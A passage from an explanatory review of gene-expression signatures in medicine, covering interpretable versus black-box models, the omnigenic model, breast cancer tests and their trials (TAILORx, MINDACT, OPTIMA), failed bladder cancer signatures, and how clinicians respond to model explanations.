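A signature such as the 70 genes cannot contain this kind of code, because the list is the same for every patient. The risk arises when software explains each patient's prediction separately. Studies of such software should test the selected features with an independently trained predictor.

### Rudin's case for sparse models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that researchers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes afterward. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that for high-stakes decisions, researchers should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and expresses doubt that a black box is ever needed.

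Results on gene expression support the claim about accuracy. Bontonou and colleagues found that logistic regression with a lasso penalty was best or tied for best on four of five cancer classification tasks, and within 0.1 percentage points of the best on the fifth. But the model was not always sparse. It used 99 genes to separate breast tumours from neighbouring healthy tissue, but 7,376 to separate tumours of many kinds from healthy tissue, which is too many for anyone to take in.

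Alalawi calls interpretable models the theoretical ideal but considers explanation methods the most practical way to examine accurate ensemble models built on clinical data. In the liver study, logistic regression had an average F1 score of 0.598 in cross-validation, compared with 0.684 for the best tree-based model. The gap is uncertain, since each disease stage had only 21 to 30 patients, but a doctor might reasonably accept a less transparent model for a gain of that size. Rudin's argument is strongest where the simple model is no less accurate, which researchers can find out only by fitting a simple model.

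The published features and weights of a sparse model describe it completely, so readers do not need SHAP or LIME to explain it and do not have to resolve disagreements between them. Readers still do not know how the team chose this model from the Rashomon set of equally good ones. Sparsity also does not make the list a more complete account of the disease, because the penalty that makes the model readable drops redundant features by design, including genes that may take part in the disease.

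### Why thousands of genes can affect one disease

In 2017 the geneticists Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model, which implies that no short list of genes can account for most of the inherited risk of a common disease. Their argument draws on genome-wide association studies, which test millions of DNA variants for a link with a trait. It runs roughly as follows:

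1. The variants with the strongest links explain only a small part of a typical trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from their genes. Most of the rest is spread over a very large number of variants with tiny effects.
2. These variants are not concentrated near genes with an obvious role in the trait. They are spread across a large share of the genes active in the relevant tissue.
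3. Genes in a cell regulate one another through dense networks, so a change in almost any active gene slightly alters the activity of many others.
4. Only a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. The others, called peripheral genes, affect it by changing the activity of core genes.
5. Peripheral genes greatly outnumber core genes, so their small effects add up to most of the heritability.

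Suppose a disease has 20 core genes that each explain 0.5% of the heritability, and 9,000 peripheral genes that each explain 0.01%. A perfect list of the core genes would cover only 10% of the heritability, even though each core gene explains 50 times as much as a peripheral one.

The first two premises are observations, and later data have supported them. One alternative explanation is that a disease combines several simpler traits, each with its own genes. Diabetes, for example, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a later paper from the model's proponents, accepts that this contributes but finds that a huge number of variants can affect even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait.

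The division into core and peripheral genes is more controversial. *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* gives the proponents' later definition, in which a core gene's product affects the trait without acting through the regulation of another gene. It also notes that the model assumes a linear relationship between core gene activity and the trait. According to *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction*, critics argue that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that research should not focus only on finding core genes. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* describes the model as well supported but proposes a different structure for type 1 diabetes, with thousands of genes acting through distinct pathways.

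A critic who rejects the idea of core genes can still accept that a short list is incomplete. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts how the statistician R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that many genes with small effects can together produce continuous variation in a trait. This older model needs no core genes, and under it a list of ten genes cannot be complete. If the critics are right, a short list would be harder to defend, because there would be no special reason to include any small group of genes.

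### Twelve thousand variants for height

Height is the best-measured case. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. These variants lie in regions that cover about a fifth of the genome, and they account for nearly all of the heritability due to common variants in people of European ancestry.

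Together the 12,111 variants explain about 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry, an average of 0.0033% each. Ten average variants would explain about 0.03%. Even a list of the ten strongest, which explain more than average, would be nearly useless for predicting height. In people of other ancestries, all 12,111 explain only about 10% to 20%.

*Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* describes height as the most extreme case reported so far. Height is unusually easy to measure, and no disease study has had 5.4 million participants. The known count for most diseases is therefore lower partly because researchers have had less data.

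These figures describe differences in height between people, not how bones grow. If everyone carries the same working version of a gene, that gene explains none of the variation in height, even if nobody could grow without it. Conversely, a variant that explains 0.003% of the variation may act through a process that biologists already understand. Finding 12,111 variants therefore does not show that explaining growth requires 12,111 separate parts.

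Grouping genes by the process they affect might give a shorter account. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* points out that even after researchers have assigned variants to genes, they often don't know how those genes affect the trait. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, address this by combining two kinds of evidence. Data from people with gene-disabling variants show how losing a gene affects a trait. Perturb-seq experiments switch off genes one by one in cultured cells and measure the activity of all the others. This shows which genes control which programmes, or groups of genes that work together.

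They combined these results to trace effects from regulator genes through programmes to three blood traits. This gives a reason for including a gene in the explanation, which an importance score does not. Programmes also have an advantage over groups formed by correlation because their links come from experiments that changed the genes. The method works only where researchers can grow a suitable type of cell, and blood traits are a favourable case. A disease that involves several organs would need many such experiments.

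### Diseases with a nearly complete list

For single-gene disorders, a list of one can be close to complete. People develop cystic fibrosis only if both of their copies of the gene *CFTR* are faulty, and they almost always develop it if both copies are severely damaged. The gene is therefore necessary and sufficient in a sense that no gene for height is. The evidence is also causal, since drugs that restore the function of the CFTR protein improve patients' lungs.

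Even this list is complete only as an explanation of who has the disease. Patients with the same two *CFTR* variants can differ greatly in how fast their lungs deteriorate, depending on infections, treatment and other genes. Similarly, a long enough repeat in the gene *HTT* causes Huntington's disease, and longer repeats tend to bring it on earlier, but people with repeats of the same length can still fall ill at ages many years apart.

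## Tests that work without explaining the disease

Since the 2000s, doctors have used gene tests to decide which women with early breast cancer need chemotherapy, although nobody has shown that the genes in these tests make tumours spread. The decision depends on whether chemotherapy would lower a woman's risk of recurrence enough to justify the side effects. If chemotherapy prevents a third of recurrences, it lowers a 30% risk by ten percentage points and a 6% risk by two. A test that reliably sorts women by risk is therefore useful even if the gene activity it measures is a by-product of the disease, or if another set of genes would work equally well.

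A test that doesn't explain the disease still has to give the same score when a laboratory repeats it, and its risk estimates have to hold in new patients. Women whose treatment is guided by the result should also do no worse than they would have without the test, which randomised trials can check directly.

### What the two tests measure

The 21-gene test, sold as Oncotype DX, measures 16 cancer-related genes and five reference genes, which correct for differences between samples. The cancer genes concern cell division, invasion and oestrogen signalling, according to *The Prognostic and Predictive Value of Genomic Assays in Guiding Adjuvant Breast*. The developers picked their candidates from genes already known to matter in breast cancer, as *Prognostic Cancer Gene Expression Signatures* explains, whereas van 't Veer's team searched the whole array for correlations. Paik and colleagues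 published the formula in 2004. Before rescaling to a range of 0 to 100, the score is

1.04 × proliferation + 0.47 × HER2 − 0.34 × oestrogen + 0.10 × invasion + 0.05 × *CD68* − 0.08 × *GSTM1* − 0.07 × *BAG1*

The first four terms are scores for groups of five, two, four and two genes. The proliferation term has by far the largest weight, so the overall score depends heavily on the process that made random gene sets predict survival in Venet's study.

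The 70-gene test, sold as MammaPrint, compares a tumour with the template described earlier and classifies the risk as high or low. Neither test requires a doctor to interpret individual genes. Sparano (2018), in *Prognostic gene expression assays in breast cancer*, estimates that the results change treatment for up to 25% of patients, usually by sparing them chemotherapy.

### TAILORx

*Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reports TAILORx, the main trial of the 21-gene test. The trial enrolled 10,273 women whose tumours responded to hormones, lacked the growth-promoting protein HER2 and had not reached the lymph nodes. Women with a score of 10 or lower received hormone therapy alone, and those with a score of 26 or higher received hormone therapy and chemotherapy. The trial randomly assigned the 6,711 women in between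 to hormone therapy either alone or with chemotherapy.

| Score | Treatment | Free of distant recurrence at nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Hormone therapy | 96.8% |
| 11–25 | Hormone therapy | 94.5% |
| 11–25 | Hormone therapy and chemotherapy | 95.0% |
| 26–100 | Hormone therapy and chemotherapy | 86.8% |

The main outcome combined invasive recurrence, a second cancer and death. The researchers had decided in advance that a hazard ratio of 1.322 without chemotherapy would be unacceptable. The observed ratio was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.24. Some women did not follow their assignment, including 18.4% of those assigned to chemotherapy, and this tends to make two treatments look alike. When the researchers compared women by the treatment they received, the ratio rose to 1.14, and the interval (0.99 to 1.31) only just excluded the unacceptable value.

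Women aged 50 or younger with scores of 16 to 25 got some benefit from chemotherapy. The ASCO Post's *TAILORx Update* reports that the main findings were unchanged after 12 years, although more recurrences occurred after the first five years than during them.

These results support leaving out chemotherapy for most women with a mid-range score, but they show less about how much the genes add to what doctors already knew. About 74% of the women in the randomised group were at low risk by tumour size and grade alone, and *Using Breast Cancer Gene Expression Signatures in Clinical Practice* criticises the trial for not comparing the test with validated prognostic models. High-grade tumours made up 50% of tumours scoring 26 or more but only 7% of those scoring 10 or less, so the score overlaps considerably with what a pathologist sees under the microscope.

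### MINDACT

The MINDACT trial of the 70-gene test measured risk in two ways, with the genes and with ordinary clinical criteria. Women at low risk by both measures did not receive chemotherapy, and women at high risk by both did. If the two measures disagreed, treatment followed one of them, chosen at random.

*70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2016) gives the first results. Of 6,693 women, 1,550 were at high clinical risk but low genomic risk. Among the women in this group who did not have chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive and free of distant metastasis after five years. The lower end of the confidence interval was 92.5%, above the 92% minimum the researchers had required.

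This result shows that the risk without chemotherapy was low, but not that chemotherapy had no effect. Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues (2021), in *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*, followed the women for longer. After eight years, 92.0% of those assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant metastasis, compared with 89.4% of those assigned to go without. At that rate, about 38 women would need chemotherapy for one to avoid distant metastasis or death within eight years. Women would differ on whether that benefit justifies chemotherapy.

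Younger women may get most of the benefit. Among women whose tumours were hormone-sensitive and HER2-negative, the difference was 5.0 percentage points in those aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points in older women. The estimate for the younger group is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 10.4, but it fits the age pattern in TAILORx. Piccart and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may help younger women partly by suppressing their ovaries, which lowers oestrogen. If so, the 70 genes predicted which women would do well without showing how the treatment worked, and a hormone drug might replace the chemotherapy.

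### OPTIMA and the guidelines in 2026

Researchers presented a third large trial, OPTIMA, in May 2026. It used Prosigna, a 50-gene test, on 4,429 patients aged 40 or older, most of whom had cancer in their lymph nodes. According to The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial*, one randomly chosen group received chemotherapy and hormone therapy as usual. Patients in the other group received chemotherapy only if their Prosigna score was above 60. Women who had not reached menopause also had treatment to suppress their ovaries, unless chemotherapy had already done so.

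About two-thirds of patients had a low score. After five years, 94.8% of low-scoring patients in the usual-treatment group were alive without invasive breast cancer, compared with 93.6% in the test-guided group. The University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026) reports that this was within the 3% difference that the researchers, patients and doctors had agreed to accept. The results were similar for women who had not reached menopause, at 95.5% and 94.2%, which fits the idea that suppressing the ovaries can replace much of chemotherapy's benefit. But the hazard ratio for these women could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.80, so the trial does not settle whether they can safely skip chemotherapy.

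Median follow-up was only four years, so the five-year figures depend on fewer than half of the patients. Kalinsky (2026), in *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer*, notes that at least half of recurrences in this type of cancer come after five years, although most of chemotherapy's benefit appears earlier. He adds that patients with four to nine affected nodes and a low score had fewer than 40 events in total. Veracyte, which makes Prosigna, provided about £1.8 million in funding and testing support, alongside more than £5.7 million of public money, according to UCLH BRC's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy*.

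In September 2026 Kalinsky called for the two main American guidelines to be revisited in the light of OPTIMA. His hospital had already begun using Prosigna for women over 40 who have not reached menopause and have one to three affected nodes. One of the guidelines, from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, had changed in January for a different reason. Targeted Oncology (2026), drawing on a press release from the maker of the 70-gene test, reports that the guideline now recognises the test as a guide to using anthracyclines, a class of chemotherapy drugs. Kalinsky's evidence for this use is three years of data from a patient registry, which is weaker than the randomised trial evidence on whether to have chemotherapy at all.

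### Different genes, mostly the same patients

The 21-gene and 70-gene tests have only one gene in common, *SCUBE2*. In 2006 Fan and colleagues applied both tests and three other gene-expression models to the same 295 Dutch tumours. Four of the five models predicted outcome and mostly agreed on which patients were at high risk. The 21-gene and 70-gene models agreed on 77% to 81% of patients.

Such agreement is possible when both panels contain many noisy measures of the same process. Suppose a gene tracks the speed of cell division with a correlation of 0.5. Two such genes with independent errors have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, and if patients are split at the median of each gene, the two splits agree on about 58% of patients. Averaging 20 such genes removes most of their individual errors and keeps the shared signal, so the average has a correlation of 0.93 with the speed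 of cell division. Two such averages with no genes in common have a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and their median splits agree on about 84% of patients.

Agreement was also easier among the Dutch tumours because some do not respond to oestrogen, and nearly every test rates such tumours as high risk. In preparatory work for OPTIMA, published in 2016, Bartlett and colleagues applied five tests to 302 oestrogen-sensitive tumours. All five tests gave the same result for only 39%. The choice of test can therefore determine whether a woman has chemotherapy, even if each test works well on average.

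### Twelve signatures that did not transfer

Signatures that share few genes may therefore still work, but researchers cannot assume that they capture the same process. In *Evaluation of gene expression-based predictors of lymph node metastasis in bladder cancer*, Johansson, Liedberg and colleagues (2025) found a case where the signatures shared few genes and also predicted poorly. Surgeons want to know before removing a bladder whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Between 2006 and 2023, researchers published 12 signatures to predict this from the tumour's gene expression, with reported AUROCs as high as 0.88.

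Johansson and colleagues tested all 12 signatures on 296 Swedish patients and 362 from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Six genes appeared in more than one signature, compared with 1.2 expected by chance. But five of the six were shared by signatures developed on the same Atlas data. Only *ICAM1* appeared in two signatures with independent training data.

The best signature had an AUROC of 0.59 in the Swedish patients, and the best signature developed on other data reached 0.65 in the Atlas. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for guessing, was at most 0.54 in the Swedish patients and 0.57 in the Atlas. Most of the original papers did not give enough detail to run the published models, so the researchers refitted models to each signature's genes. The test therefore measures how informative the genes are, not how well the exact published formulas work. A simpler score that averaged each signature's genes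 did slightly better, with a maximum AUROC of 0.63 in the Swedish patients and 0.68 for independent signatures in the Atlas. These last figures may be too high, because the researchers sometimes had to infer from the test patients whether a gene should count for or against spread.

They then developed new signatures to see whether the earlier teams had simply picked the wrong genes. When they chose genes using a whole cohort, the models' AUROC in that cohort was 0.96 for the Swedish patients and 0.89 for the Atlas. The same models scored 0.60 and 0.62 in the other cohort. Cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in each round had already shown similarly weak performance, with best values of 0.57 and 0.67.

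The genes associated with spread also differed between the two cohorts. After correction for multiple testing, there were 910 in the Atlas data and one in the Swedish data. When the 10% of genes most increased in patients whose cancer had spread were compared across cohorts, 225 appeared in both lists. For the 10% most decreased, 257 did. Chance alone would give 163 in each case. The extra overlap suggests that the cohorts share some biology, but too little to predict spread well.

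An earlier study reported that four of these signatures predicted lymph node status in outside data, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.92. Johansson and colleagues found that 63% of the tumours in one of that study's two datasets were at an early stage, when surgeons do not remove the bladder and nobody examines the lymph nodes. Those patients could not have had a confirmed node status.

The contrast with breast cancer probably comes from the outcome being predicted. Recurrence in hormone-sensitive breast cancer is closely linked to cell division, which many gene panels can measure because it affects the activity of several hundred genes. Spread to the lymph nodes may depend on a few cells or a brief event whose signal is lost when a laboratory averages gene expression over a whole piece of tumour.

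### What people do with a short list

Supporters of short lists often argue that people can check a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in 2021 in experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the model's predictions and the same information about the apartments, but only some saw the model's weights.

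Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, which occurred with unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than its size would suggest. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from noticing what was odd about the apartment.

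Calculating a prediction is thus a different skill from recognising a bad one. The experiments tested members of the public on a familiar subject, property prices, so they cannot show how oncologists would use a gene signature. Oncologists know more about cancer than laypeople know about property prices, but few have any expectation about how much weight *SCUBE2* should get. A separate study is therefore needed to test whether a shorter gene list would help oncologists catch errors.

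Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray it had used.

Some clinicians instead saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the image reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heat maps differ from lists of genes or proteins, but an artefact in such a list would probably be even harder to recognise, since the clinicians at least knew what a normal chest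 X-ray looks like.

A newer study, by Hur and colleagues in 2025, tested explanations closer to feature lists. It gave 63 doctors software advice on how much blood to order before an operation and measured how far they moved from their own first answer towards the advice. On average they moved 50% of the way when they saw only the prediction, 61% when they also saw a SHAP chart of the most important features, and 73% when the chart came with a written clinical explanation. This shows that a plausible account of the features, which gene signatures usually come with, makes doctors more willing to follow a model. Because the study measured acceptance, it does not show that the doctors became better at telling good advice from bad.

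### What reporting rules and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report how they chose the candidate predictors, how they built and validated the model, and how others can obtain the model, data and code. The bladder cancer signatures would have been much easier to test if their papers had followed it. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a team could make the mistake of selecting genes using all its patients and still comply by describing accurately what it did. The checklist does not require researchers to repeat the selection on resamples or compare their panel with random ones.

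Regulators focus on whether a finished test measures accurately and predicts what its maker claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the 70-gene test in 2007 and Prosigna in 2013, although Targeted Oncology calls the 70-gene test the only cleared genomic assay for early breast cancer. The 21-gene test reached the market as a laboratory's own test, a category the FDA largely does not review. In March 2025, a federal court struck down the agency's attempt to change this. Laboratories that run their own tests still need certification, which mainly concerns measurement quality.

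The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on software that uses AI recommends independent test data, results for relevant patient subgroups and a plan for monitoring performance after release. European law on diagnostic tests requires evidence of "scientific validity", which it defines as the association of a marker with a clinical condition or physiological state. A maker can meet this requirement without showing that the marker causes the condition or state. The law also requires repeatable measurements, so the same sample should give the same result. A test can be repeatable in this sense even if data from another group of patients would have led to the selection of different genes.

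None of these rules specifically requires a test of selection stability or a random-panel control. This is defensible for a finished test, because nobody selects the genes again once the formula is fixed, and a trial can show that following the score is safe. A random-panel control would still help a hospital judge whether a cheaper measure of cell division might work as well. The omission matters more in papers that present a new signature as a finding about the disease, because regulators never review that claim, so journals and their reviewers have to ask for both checks.
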